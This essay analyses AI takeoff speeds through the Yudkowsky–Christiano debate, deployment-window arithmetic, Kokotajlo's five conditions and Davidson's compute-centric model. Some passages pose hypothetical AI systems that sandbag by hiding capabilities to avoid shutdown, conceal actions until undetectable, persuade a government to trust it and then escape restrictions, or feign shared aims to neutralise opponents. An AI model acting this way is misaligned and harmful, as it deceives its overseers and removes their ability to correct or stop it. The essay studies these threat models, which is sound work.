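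Part of his objection still applies even with Christiano's intermediate AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a government has to approve a self-driving car, but a catastrophe can happen without anyone's approval. A rule that stops a hospital from using an AI system for three years doesn't by itself slow the laboratory working on the system's successor. Stricter rules on use could therefore leave less AI in service when a dangerous system appears, even if it appears no sooner.

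The essay also suggests that useful abilities might go unused because an AI hides them. Suppose a system wants to destroy humanity, has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and expects to need an IQ of 800 to design a weapon that could do it. Its best plan is to seem less capable than it is for a year, in case people turn it off. During that year, firms would use only the abilities it chose to show, and growth would be lower than its real capability allowed. This requires an AI that is already scheming against people and can avoid getting caught, so it can't explain slow adoption of systems that aren't scheming.

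### Self-improvement and the chain reaction

AI that improves AI could close the deployment window before firms can react. Christiano expected that, as with other abilities, AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it. At some point, he said, people and AI together will make progress in AI twice as fast as people could alone. Doubling the speed again might take another six months, and the next doubling three. That is a very fast takeoff by ordinary standards, but it begins at a human pace. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers only once it can double its capability in ten seconds, rather than when it is about as fast as they are.

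Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work like that, and gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Its behaviour depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. If k is below 1, a single fission leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) fissions, counting itself, before the reaction dies out. When k is 0.999, that is 1,000 fissions. When k is 1.001, the reaction keeps growing, and after 10,000 generations there are about 22,000 times as many fissions per generation as at the start. If AI has a similar threshold, a system just below it would produce a few improvements and stop, and people would learn little from it about a system just above the threshold.

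*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* expresses puzzlement at the nuclear analogy, since AI has no obvious equivalent of neutrons getting lost. It argues that any AI that can reliably improve itself is over the threshold in some sense, and that what matters is how long each improvement takes. The essay imagines Elon Musk, immortal and with a computer for a brain, working alone on making himself smarter. His first breakthrough takes a year. The second might take longer, because he has already made the easiest one, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter.

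The arithmetic of chain reactions supports the essay on this. With k at 1.001, a reaction needs about 693 generations to double. That takes less than 12 minutes if each generation lasts a second, and about 58 years if each lasts a month. Growth continues once a system crosses the threshold, but its speed depends on the length of each cycle and on how far above the threshold the system gets. Yudkowsky thought AI would go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in about a month, or possibly an hour. Christiano expected a slower start, but neither had measured how long a cycle takes.

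The essay also doubts that AI would go straight from being little help with research to doing all of it. Before a breakthrough takes no human labour, it will take a thousandth of an hour, so removing the last person shouldn't change much. In some laboratories, interns presumably do most of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems, which suggests that a system could do two-thirds of the research without being able to do the rest. This is plausible, but it assumes that researchers can hand over the easy parts separately, and extra help with those parts won't speed up research if the professor is the bottleneck.

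Christiano granted that delayed deployment could lead to a sudden takeoff. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or something unrelated to its abilities prevented them, and then that suddenly changed. The same could happen in the wider economy, for instance if parliament suddenly dropped a rule that had kept AI out of bookkeeping.

### An illustration of the deployment window

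If Christiano is right that useful AI comes before dangerous AI, how much does the speed of growth matter? The following model is only an illustration, and several of its inputs are invented.

The length of the deployment window is the number of capability doublings between "useful" and "dangerous", multiplied by the time each doubling takes. Capability here means the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If AI becomes useful enough for wide adoption at one-hour tasks and dangerous at 160-hour tasks (about a month of full-time work), the window spans log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 doublings.

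METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in January 2026 that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, are close to four months. The window lasts 1.8 years if the length doubles every 89 days, 2.4 years if it doubles every four months and 4.3 years if it doubles every seven months.

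For adoption, take the share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI, which was 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. Suppose adoption follows a logistic curve, a common kind of S-curve that starts slowly, steepens and levels off as it runs out of firms. On such a curve the ratio of users to non-users multiplies by the same factor every year. It rose from 18/82 to 22/78 in eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.46 a year. If the window opens in July 2026 and lasts T years, then at its end

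users / non-users = (22/78) × 1.46^T.

For the 4.3-year window, the ratio is about 1.4, so 58% of firms use AI when the dangerous system appears. For the shorter windows, 41% and 36% of firms do.

| Assumptions | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the window in the main case | 1.8 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Firms using AI when it closes, main case | 36% | 41% | 58% |
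| The same, if AI is dangerous at 16-hour tasks | 29% | 32% | 40% |
| The same, if only half of all firms will ever use AI | 33% | 36% | 43% |
| The same, if the window opened in February 2025 | 24% | 29% | 45% |
| The same, if adoption speeds up in step with capability | 41% | 41% | 41% |

*Illustrative calculations. Each of the lower rows changes one assumption of the main case.*

In the main case, slower growth means more deployment, but not in proportion to the length of the window. With the slowest growth, the window is 2.4 times as long as with the fastest, but the share of firms using AI at its end is only about 1.6 times as high. One reason is that 22% of firms were already using AI when the window opened, regardless of its length.

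The doubling times and the two survey figures come from measurements. The one-hour and 160-hour thresholds, the opening date and the assumption that every firm will eventually use AI are made up. The opening date is also wrong, since AI systems could do one-hour tasks before July 2026. If the window opens earlier, fewer firms are using AI when it closes, as the table shows. Each halving of the danger threshold also removes one doubling from the window.

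The curve is less reliable than the precise percentages make it look. A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling can pass through any two rising points below that ceiling, so the fit is no evidence that adoption follows such a curve. If the July 2026 figure had been 21%, the share at the end of the longest window would be 48%, and if it had been 23%, the share would be 68%. A change of one percentage point in one survey therefore moves the result by about 10 points, nearly half the 22-point gap between the results for the slowest and fastest growth in capability.

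In the model, firms get more time to deploy AI if growth is slower after AI becomes useful, but not if AI simply becomes useful later, because dangerous capabilities are then delayed by the same amount. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also favors a slower takeoff over a later start, on safety grounds. It argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so people should be willing to give up some time before takeoff to get more during it.

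### When the relation fails

The main case assumes that the ratio of firms that use AI to firms that don't grows by a fixed factor each year. If Christiano is right about deployment lag, the pace of adoption depends instead on how good the AI is. The last row of the table shows a simple version of this, in which the ratio grows by a fixed factor with each doubling of capability. It assumes that capability doubled every four months between the two surveys. Every window contains 7.3 doublings, so 41% of firms use AI at the end of each one, regardless of how fast capability grows.

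Adoption might speed up even more than that. Firms put off by unreliable systems could all adopt them at once when the systems stopped needing supervision, and then faster growth would bring more deployment. Adoption might also speed up less, because training staff and rewriting contracts take time however capable the software is. Slower growth probably gives some extra deployment, but less than the extra time alone would suggest. This is awkward for Christiano, because the more the adoption lag shrinks as AI improves, the safer his claim that powerful AI will arrive in a changed world, but the less that claim depends on a slow takeoff.

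The model also puts usefulness and danger on one scale, with danger further along, but real abilities may not come in that order. A system might find security holes well enough to help a criminal, who can tolerate nine failures in ten, before it is reliable enough for a bank to trust with its accounts. If the dangerous ability comes first, there is no deployment window in the sense used here, and slower growth only lengthens the period when AI is dangerous but not yet very useful. Yudkowsky's claim about precursors implies a less extreme case, in which earlier systems are useful but the truly valuable ability arrives at the same time as the dangerous one.

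Developers' decisions can also keep slower growth from leading to more deployment. If a company keeps a capable system to itself or sells it to only a few customers, other firms can't adopt it, however long dangerous capabilities take to appear.

A developer can also use a great deal of AI without any customers. Once it has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. If a company can run a million copies and moves the 900,000 its customers are using to its own research one weekend, the share of firms using its AI drops to almost nothing, but a million copies are still at work. Christiano made the related point that wide adoption "doesn't have to mean that many people." Google was then about 1% of the American economy, and in the future he was describing, Google and its peers might be 10–20%.

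The share of firms using AI is only one measure of how much AI is in use. A firm counts as a user whether its owner asks a chatbot to reword one letter a month or AI handles every insurance claim it receives. Suppose all firms are the same size. If, in a slower takeoff, 58% of firms give 2% of their work to AI by the time dangerous capabilities appear, AI does a little over 1% of all work. If, in a faster takeoff, 36% of firms give it 20% of their work by that point, it does about 7%. The faster takeoff would then have fewer firms using AI, but about six times as much work depending on it.

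## Whether the definitions hold if catastrophe comes first

The doubling-time test compares two periods of extraordinary growth, neither of which Yudkowsky expects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he objected to the description in *Takeoff speeds* of the fast view as growth rising from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

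He gave the 5% from memory, and Christiano put the normal rate at 3–4%. At these rates, output grows by 13–22% over four years, far less than a doubling.

Yudkowsky thinks world output tends to return to its trend whatever people invent, but that an AI able to build microscopic machines by itself would not be held to that trend, because it would need no permits or customers. He also argues that people might see no smaller version of the catastrophe beforehand, because the AI's behaviour would change suddenly even if its ability to hide improved smoothly. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing suspicious. It would act only once it could hide everything.

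### Applying the test to four catastrophes

Suppose that everyone dies while growth is still normal, and nothing afterward counts as output. Output never doubles within four years or within one, so the test gives no answer. Calling the takeoff fast because it wasn't slow would mean that a world where AI disappoints and output grows by 3% a year forever also has a fast takeoff.

The answer changes if the AI's own production counts as world output. Yudkowsky grants that if an AI transforming the solar system over a few days is "the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles", no four-year doubling will come before it, so takeoff counts as fast.

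It isn't obvious that such production should count toward world output. In Yudkowsky's picture the AI turns the world into paperclips, the traditional example of a worthless goal. Suppose world output was $100 trillion a year and a one-gram paperclip sold for a cent before all human production stopped. Measured at those old prices, output has doubled once the AI makes 20 quadrillion paperclips in a year, which takes 20 billion tonnes of metal. Measured at new prices, output is zero because nobody is left to buy a paperclip.

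In a third kind of catastrophe, output doubles over four years and everyone dies before it ever doubles in one. In Yudkowsky's made-up example, a group uses an advanced language model on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few rich countries to open their borders and let people build houses. World output doubles over the next four years, and somebody happens to take those same four years to develop the AI that ends the world. Yudkowsky commented, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES," though he didn't think this scenario was likely.

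Christiano's wording is unclear if catastrophe comes after a four-year doubling but before any one-year doubling. His definition requires the four-year doubling to come "before the first 1 year interval" of doubling, which could mean only that no one-year doubling came earlier, or could also imply that one eventually happens. In spirit the takeoff is slow, since people lived through four years of growth at about 19% a year and had plenty of time to notice.

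In the last case, people lose control first and the economy speeds up afterwards. Kokotajlo imagines a government that joins with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's main computing centres. They scale up existing designs into a roughly human-level AI that is clumsy with physical objects but good at science and at predicting what people will do. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI convinces the government, against the advice of some safety researchers, that certain restrictions will keep it safe, and the point of no return passes. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles over one year, because the AI is too expensive to do much ordinary work and it takes time to get more computers and escape the restrictions.

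An AI that costs about $10,000 an hour to run at human speed could win an argument with a government long before it changed the economy. It would have to become 400 times cheaper to compete with a worker who costs $25 an hour, but a government could easily afford the roughly $88 million a year needed to run one copy continuously.

| What happens | Four-year doubling | One-year doubling | Result of the test |
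|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at normal growth, and no output follows | never | never | no answer |
| Everyone dies at normal growth, and the AI's production counts as output | none beforehand | right after the catastrophe | fast |
| Output doubles over four years, then everyone dies | before the catastrophe | never | unclear, but slow in spirit |
| People lose control at normal growth, and the economy then speeds up in stages | after the loss of control | later still | slow |

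Everyone alive would experience the first two rows the same way, and the two are only counted differently. The last row is the most misleading guide to how much AI people will be using when dangerous capabilities appear. This takeoff is slow by the test, but the firms that adopted AI during the four-year doubling did so when it was already too late to prevent the catastrophe.

### Growth and loss of control have separate causes

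Kokotajlo gives a general reason to expect mismatches like this. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI capability, but different capabilities may cause them, and each effect follows after its own delay.

In symbols (which are not his), let t_g be the date when AI that could speed up the world economy first exists, and L_g the delay before output actually speeds up. Let t_p and L_p be the same for AI that could bring on the point of no return. The point of no return comes first if

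t_p + L_p < t_g + L_g.

Suppose AI that could speed up the economy arrives in 2030, and AI that could take control arrives two years later, in 2032. If factories, contracts and regulators delay the economic effect by four years, growth speeds up in 2034. If taking control needs only six months, the point of no return comes in mid-2032, before growth speeds up, even though the AI that could take control arrived later.

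Kokotajlo concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the two events will happen together, since they would have to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays are similar. That seems right, but it doesn't show which event will come first. For that, he relies on a list of ways people could lose control while growth was still normal.

Some of the definitions depend on cost and speed. To raise world output, AI has to do a great many jobs more cheaply than people do, but a single very capable system could be the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day. Unlike political influence, new products also need testing and factories, and they have to compete with established firms whose testing and factories are already paid for.

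An AI might not have to seize anything. Kokotajlo describes the current opposition to a dangerous AI as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos that likes to write blog posts". If the method meant to make the AI safe had failed, the AI would only have to support the respected people who were already saying it had worked.

In other scenarios, the useful technology exists but hasn't reached the economy. Superpowers in a kind of cold war might keep most of their best AI research off the market. Or research tools might improve so quickly that by the time one generation pushed growth above 3%, several later generations would exist and one would be dangerous. Kokotajlo adds that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can noticeably speed up world growth (to 9% a year or more). As a historical precedent, he cites the European conquests that came before growth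 picked up.

He also sketches a more ambitious argument. If the important abilities arrive together, AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything, and output is a useless guide. If they arrive separately, the economically useful ones could come before or after the dangerous ones. The second case is a weak argument that danger will come first, since AI might make firms richer for ten years before it could deceive a government.

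Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, according to Kokotajlo, who talked to him about the essay. His most helpful reply was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms can deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. In the example above, shorter cycles would reduce the economic delay. If it fell from four years to six months, growth would speed up in the middle of 2030, two years before the point of no return.

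This is a good answer to the claim that people will lose control in an economy that still looks normal. But it doesn't show that a four-year doubling would come first, because output takes time to double even after growth has begun to speed up. Two years at 18.9%, the rate that doubles output in four, adds only 41%. So growth could speed up before the point of no return, as Christiano expects, without a four-year doubling being complete by then. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he asked whether, if the world began its "final descent" in 2025, it would have to last until 2029 so that output could double first. Christiano answered that some important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed in that case, and that he wouldn't put much weight on it.

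### How many things have to go right

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why he thought Yudkowsky would put the chance of a slow takeoff by this test far below 30%. He argued that a slow takeoff needs many things to be true at once. AI that could double the economy has to be possible before the world ends, and superintelligence must not arrive in under four years, whether through that AI or by another route. Researchers have to choose to develop the useful AI, businesses have to find a wide range of large uses for it, and regulators have to let them. Bensinger also read the test as requiring that a one-year doubling eventually happen, so a four-year doubling followed immediately by catastrophe would not count as a slow takeoff.

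If these six conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance, all six would hold 53% of the time. At 70% each, the figure is 12%. But they aren't independent. If superintelligence turns out to be very hard to build, for instance, businesses and regulators also have much longer to act. Almost any future, including the one Yudkowsky expects, looks unlikely if one divides it into enough steps.

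Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks down fast catastrophe in the same way. A superintelligent system must exist, and it must already know what it needs to know or learn it quickly. It must then quickly turn that knowledge into control of something catastrophic. "Quickly" here means within minutes to a couple of weeks. The knowledge and control together must be enough to do the damage, and the system must use them for harm without delay. Luuk particularly doubts the learning step, because physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, but he allows that the process could be much faster in purely digital fields.

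Bensinger's list gives conditions that are meant to be necessary for a slow takeoff, so a slow takeoff can be no more likely than all of them holding together. The conditions on Luuk's list are sufficient for a fast catastrophe, which is therefore at least as likely as all of those holding. Many futures satisfy neither list, such as one in which people lose control gradually over ten years while output grows at 3%.

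Kokotajlo found Bensinger's reasons persuasive. He had put fast takeoff at 70% on an intuitive definition, and said he would raise that to about 85% under the doubling test. He later commented that recent progress had made him more confident, because it made powerful AI seem closer. He expects output to double in a year or less once superintelligence exists, so takeoff would be slow only if weaker systems were widely used for long enough to double the economy first. There isn't much time for that if superintelligence is just a few years away.

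The arithmetic supports him. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and output grew by 3% last year. A four-year doubling could finish in time only if growth jumped immediately to about 25% a year and stayed there. This argument doesn't depend on a catastrophe, so under the same test, someone who expected superintelligence in three years and was sure it would be friendly should also predict a fast takeoff.

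### Kokotajlo's five conditions

Kokotajlo would rather define slow takeoff by the features that make people care about it. He lists five, and counts a takeoff as slower the more fully it has them during the "crucial period", the time leading up to the first major point at which AI might put the future beyond people's control.

The first is warning shots before any catastrophic failure. Heterogeneity means that the AI systems that matter are diverse, not all, say, adjusted copies of one model. Risk awareness means that many more people are much more worried about AI than when he wrote. Multipolarity means that many projects share in the progress and no small group of them dominates it. Craziness means that important things are happening fast and new technologies have changed the strategic situation from what people expected.

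A commenter, Ofer, suggested adding a foreseeability condition, which requires that nobody builds an AI with a transformative ability when most influential people think such an AI is very unlikely to appear within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea.

These conditions can all hold in a takeoff that is fast by the doubling test. In Kokotajlo's example, new technology takes several years to affect world output, but an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. Many companies are making enormous profits from weaker AI, there have been plenty of warning shots, and everyone is alarmed, but the point of no return comes before growth speeds up. Soon afterwards, AI research accelerates and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. Enormous profits are compatible with normal growth because the world economy is so large. If AI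 companies add a trillion dollars to a $100 trillion economy over four years, they raise growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

The expensive AI that persuades its government to side with it is the opposite case, because its takeoff is slow by the doubling test but fast by Kokotajlo's conditions.

The conditions are closer than output to what people want to know, but they don't really measure speed. A very fast takeoff could begin with an accident so frightening that everyone became aware of the risk within a week, and a slow one could be concentrated in two companies throughout. Kokotajlo admits that his definition has no precise criteria and says he would rather work to sharpen the right definition than have a sharp definition of the wrong thing. Until the criteria are precise, two people could live through the same five years and disagree about whether takeoff had been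 slow.

### Why bets and forecasts suffer

In their conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on. Christiano suggested that world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom", which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky thought that would be hard, and wanted to exclude a year of recovery from a pandemic. They disagreed enough to bet, but Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky wouldn't "get to win until doom".

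Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something that would favour Yudkowsky earlier. Christiano predicted that Codex would start at less than $10 million a year in revenue and then perhaps double every year. Yudkowsky said he could not justifiably be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if nearly every programmer adopted it within two. He might have bet on "literally anything else but that", but Christiano didn't think that he himself was any more surprised than Yudkowsky when something failed to make money. Yudkowsky did say that AI clearly causing 10% growth would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true, though it was also possible under his own view. They stopped for the night without agreeing on terms.

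The payment problem is easier to solve, because the person who expects survival can pay in advance. Suppose Christiano thinks 10% growth before doom is 80% likely and Yudkowsky thinks it is 10% likely (both figures are invented). Christiano gives Yudkowsky $100 now, and Yudkowsky pays him $400 if that growth comes first. Ignoring interest, Christiano expects to gain $220 and Yudkowsky expects to gain $60, and Yudkowsky gets his $100 even if the world later ends. But if the world ends just as the bet is decided in Yudkowsky's favour, the public still learns nothing from the result.

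Evidence is lopsided in the same way. Suppose Alice thinks a catastrophe will come only at the end of a ten-year boom, and Bob thinks it is equally likely at any moment in those ten years. Someone who initially gave the two views even odds should be 67% confident in Alice's after five years without a catastrophe, and 91% after nine. Bob can lose credibility every year and still be right, and only a catastrophe before the end of the boom would clearly vindicate him, by which time nobody could use that evidence.

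A defender of slow takeoff suggested in 2023 that AI revenue could provide earlier evidence. He expected AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth. If takeoff is fast, he assumed, annual revenue before explosive growth is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion on a logarithmic scale, a range of six factors of ten. Once revenue reaches $1 billion a year, it has passed a third of that range, which multiplies the original odds on slow takeoff by 1.5. At $100 billion, it has passed two-thirds, which multiplies the original odds by 3.

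The person he was arguing with replied that believing in fast takeoff no more commits someone to a forecast of AI revenue than believing in the conservation of energy commits them to a half-life for tritium. This goes a little too far, because a fast takeoff does require that weaker AI doesn't transform the economy first. But the even spread is hard to defend. In 2021 Yudkowsky had already mentioned AI companions as a possible hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years, so revenue of $100 billion should hardly count against his view. He did call trillions of dollars of AI investment with revenues to match "pretty darn prohibited" on his view, and people could observe that in time.

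Forecasting sites can't score anyone after human extinction, which distorts the forecasts. Suppose Ann gives a 10% chance to a slow takeoff by 2050, 30% to ordinary growth throughout, and 60% to everyone dying while growth is still normal. A site using a standard scoring rule can only score her if she survives, so she does best by forecasting a slow takeoff at 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. Ben gives slow takeoff 25%, ordinary growth 75%, and extinction no chance, so he also forecasts 25%, and readers of the site can't tell that Ann thinks extinction is more likely than not.

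Metaculus forecasts give a 57% chance of a four-year doubling of world output before a one-year doubling, but, oddly, only a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050. WilliamKiely (2020) asked the second question in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output*. Metaculus has scheduled both questions to resolve on 1 January 2050, so a later deadline can't explain the gap. Forecasters may similarly be answering the first question assuming that some such doubling happens, though its wording doesn't state that condition.

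If they are, the two figures are consistent. A one-year doubling normally completes a four-year doubling as well, so the 43% covers both slow and fast takeoffs. If 57% of that probability is for slow takeoff, the chance by 2050 is about 25% for slow takeoff and about 18% for fast takeoff. The remaining probability covers every future in which output never doubles that quickly, whether because AI disappoints or because everyone dies first.

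The gap may also be partly noise. Metaculus showed 34% for WilliamKiely's question in December 2024, with 91 forecasters, and 43% in October 2025, with 92.

One can also ask people with opposing views which near-term events would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt with 22 participants. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates most. Bets on such questions can be settled while people are alive to collect, which avoids the problem with Christiano's bet. Neither side moved much towards the other during the study.

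### Possible repairs

The simplest change to the test is to ask whether a four-year doubling was complete by the point of no return. The answer is then a definite "no" if extinction comes while growth is still normal, whether or not paperclips count as output. It is also "no" if the economy booms only after people have lost control, and "yes" if catastrophe follows a four-year doubling.

Nobody may know when the point of no return has passed, and historians might later disagree about the year. A "no" on the repaired test also wouldn't always mean that the danger came quickly. If persuasion tools slowly ruined public debate over 15 years of normal growth, there would be no four-year doubling before the point of no return, just as in a sudden takeover. The test is therefore better at showing whether AI had changed the economy before the danger came than at showing how quickly the danger came.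 Reporting the actual growth over the four years before the point of no return, say 13% or 70%, would at least distinguish a near doubling from normal growth.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra measures how many years of progress in physical technology happen in each calendar year, and doesn't use output. If batteries had been improving by 5% a year and then improved by 63% in one year, that would be ten years of progress. She accepts that output also matters, but says it introduces complications her argument doesn't need.

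Her measure is useful because it bears directly on power. If six months' lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the country in front can probably impose its will on everyone else. The measure can also detect a fast takeoff in which nobody sells anything, as long as somebody can see the technology. But it is harder to say how many years of progress a completely new invention represents, and an AI that killed people with an existing virus might score close to zero. The measure also starts only when AI can do all of science. By then, people may have been using AI everywhere for years or may already have lost control, so the measure can't show how much AI was in use before the danger.

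The remaining fix is to make the test conditional on survival. Forecasters would say whether a four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling if people remain in control long enough to see the one-year doubling, and any bet would be void if they don't. Metaculus already has conditional questions. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, forecasters gave a 59% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. Forecasters can also estimate the order of events directly. In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), they estimate how long before or after AGI arrives output will first be 25% higher than in every previous year. The median answer was about four years after, but forecasters gave more than a quarter chance that the growth would come first.

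A forecast conditional on survival and a takeoff is easy to settle, but it leaves out the future that Yudkowsky thinks most likely. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to extinction while growth is still normal, 15% to a slow takeoff that people survive, 5% to a fast takeoff that they survive, and 20% to no takeoff. Given survival and a takeoff, this forecaster's chance of a slow takeoff is 75%. An optimist who gives 75% to a slow takeoff, 25% to a fast one and nothing to extinction would give the same answer. Their disagreement is visible only if they also estimate the chance that people lose control before output has doubled within any four-year period.

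## What growth models imply

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mostly from examples and simple arithmetic, and neither worked out how spending on AI turns into capability year by year. Davidson built a model of this in 2023, and other researchers have since modelled how developers allocate their computing power and whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement. None of these models includes the time firms need to adopt a new ability, and only the ones about allocating computing power include a catastrophe.

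### Davidson's compute-centric model

In Davidson's model, an AI system's capability depends on its effective compute, which is the computation used to train it multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the economy's cognitive tasks. This raises output and attracts investment, which funds more chips and research. AI also does some of the research on chips and algorithms, so both improve faster and the next system is more capable.

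Davidson mainly measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. This depends on what AI can do, not on how many firms use it. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the measure also requires enough chips to run as many copies as the work needs. An AI that can do half of all tasks automates very little if the world has only enough chips for one copy.

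The length of takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute the 100% system needs than the 20% system, and on how quickly effective compute grows in between. In his slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimates that the effective compute of the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year over the previous decade. Between the 20% and 100% systems he expects about twentyfold a year. Spending would grow more slowly than before, because budgets and the world's supply of chips are limited, but help from AI would roughly double the pace of progress in hardware and algorithms. His median for the gap is a factor of about 3,000, so crossing it takes

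ln 3,000 / ln 20 ≈ 2.7 years.

Takeoff lasts six months if the gap is a factor of 10 and growth is a hundredfold a year, and 16 years if the gap is a factor of 100 million and growth is about threefold a year.

Nobody has measured how much more training compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of human tasks to doing all of them. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) gives reasons to think the gap could be small or large. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and making an AI model three times larger takes about ten times the training compute. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of human tasks even with training, ten times the compute might be enough, and AI could cross the gap in about nine months. But people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it in farming, with machines that were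 nowhere near able to do the rest. AI could similarly take over a fifth of today's tasks by methods that don't work for the others.

Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than most work, because there is plenty of code to learn from and researchers can change their own working methods. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, he thinks it might be doing 20–40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up grows as AI takes over more of the research. In his simulations, this feedback shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, so a three-year takeoff would otherwise have taken seven or eight years.

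He adjusted the model's results by judgement to get the following probabilities, all of which assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Davidson's 2023 estimates of the time from 20% to 100% | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| The same, if AGI needs much less training compute | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Tasks in AI research only | 10% | 30% | 70% |

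*The main estimates use a median requirement of 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms, and the lower requirement is about 10³¹.*

A lower training requirement for AGI makes takeoff faster because it leaves less room for a wide gap between the 20% system and AGI. When Davidson wrote, he thought AI could not yet readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks, so if AGI was close, the 20% system had to be close to AGI too. He also thought AGI was unlikely by 2030, so someone who now expects it within a few years should probably give more weight to the faster estimates. Davidson warned that new arguments could easily change all of these numbers.

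### The doubling-time test applied to his medians

One of Davidson's slides gives the median doubling time of world output at several dates before AI could do every task. The model doesn't include a catastrophe, so output keeps growing.

| Years before AI could automate all tasks | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median doubling time of world output, in years | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Equivalent yearly growth | 3.3% | 8.6% | 33% | 169% |

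Applying Christiano's test requires filling in the dates between these columns. If the doubling time shrinks by a steady percentage each year between one column and the next, the first one-year doubling starts about 22 months before full automation. Output multiplies by about 1.84 in the four years before that doubling starts, so on the strict reading this is narrowly a fast takeoff. Other reasonable ways of filling the gaps give factors from 1.74 to 1.92. The path also fails Christiano's companion test, since output multiplies by about 1.7 in the eight years before its first two-year doubling.

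Davidson's version of the test, in the *Takeoff speeds report*, divides the length of each doubling by the length of the next. He calls takeoff fast if the ratio is 4 or more and slow if it is 2 or less. On the interpolated path, the doubling just before the one-year doubling takes about 5.3 years, so the ratio is about 5.3 and takeoff is fast by this measure too. This is somewhat more abrupt than his best guess of a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 followed by ratios slightly below 2. He gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8.

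These results depend heavily on the meaning of "doubling time", which the slide doesn't define. The calculation above treats it as the pace of growth at each date. If it instead means how long output's latest doubling took, the one-year doubling starts about 2.3 years before full automation, when output has just doubled in about 2.7 years, and takeoff is slow.

The medians also may not match any single run of the model. Davidson ran it many times with different inputs, and the run with the median growth ten years before full automation is probably not the run with the median growth one year before. Since the path made from medians is so close to the dividing line, a large share of the runs probably fall on each side.

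A more serious limitation for questions about deployment, acknowledged in the slides, is that the model assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it. If every ability instead took five years to affect the economy, and lower revenue had no effect on investment, the whole growth path would move five years later without changing shape, so the result of the doubling-time test would stay the same. But on the day AI became able to do every cognitive task, output would be growing by 8.6% a year instead of more than 169%. With a ten-year lag it would be growing by 3.3%, close to what Yudkowsky expects people to see just before the end.

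Growth would be more sudden if the deployment lag shrank as AI improved. For example, if the abilities AI had five years before full automation took five years to spread, and those of the system that achieved full automation took one year, their effects would arrive only a year apart.

Output can also lag behind capability because production needs physical capital as well as cognitive labour. In the report's model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold without more physical capital or better technology. That is still two doublings, so a shortage of capital would not by itself prevent output from doubling in a year.

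### How much use Davidson expects

Outside the model, Davidson's post estimates how long adoption would take. He expects about three years between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them. If the AI is aligned, he expects about ten years between people using it for 20% of economic tasks and for more than 95%. Adoption takes longer in his view because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers will try to block systems that would replace them, and people will be wary of letting AI make important decisions even if it seems safe.

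Some of the delay might come from the developers. A lab that could automate its own research might prefer to use its computers to build a better system rather than to serve customers. It would start selling on a large scale only when further improvement became difficult, and by then it might have a superhuman system that could help overcome regulators' objections. AI's impact would then grow very suddenly after a long delay. Davidson also expects a sudden impact if AI is misaligned, because AI systems trying to take control wouldn't wait for people to deploy them.

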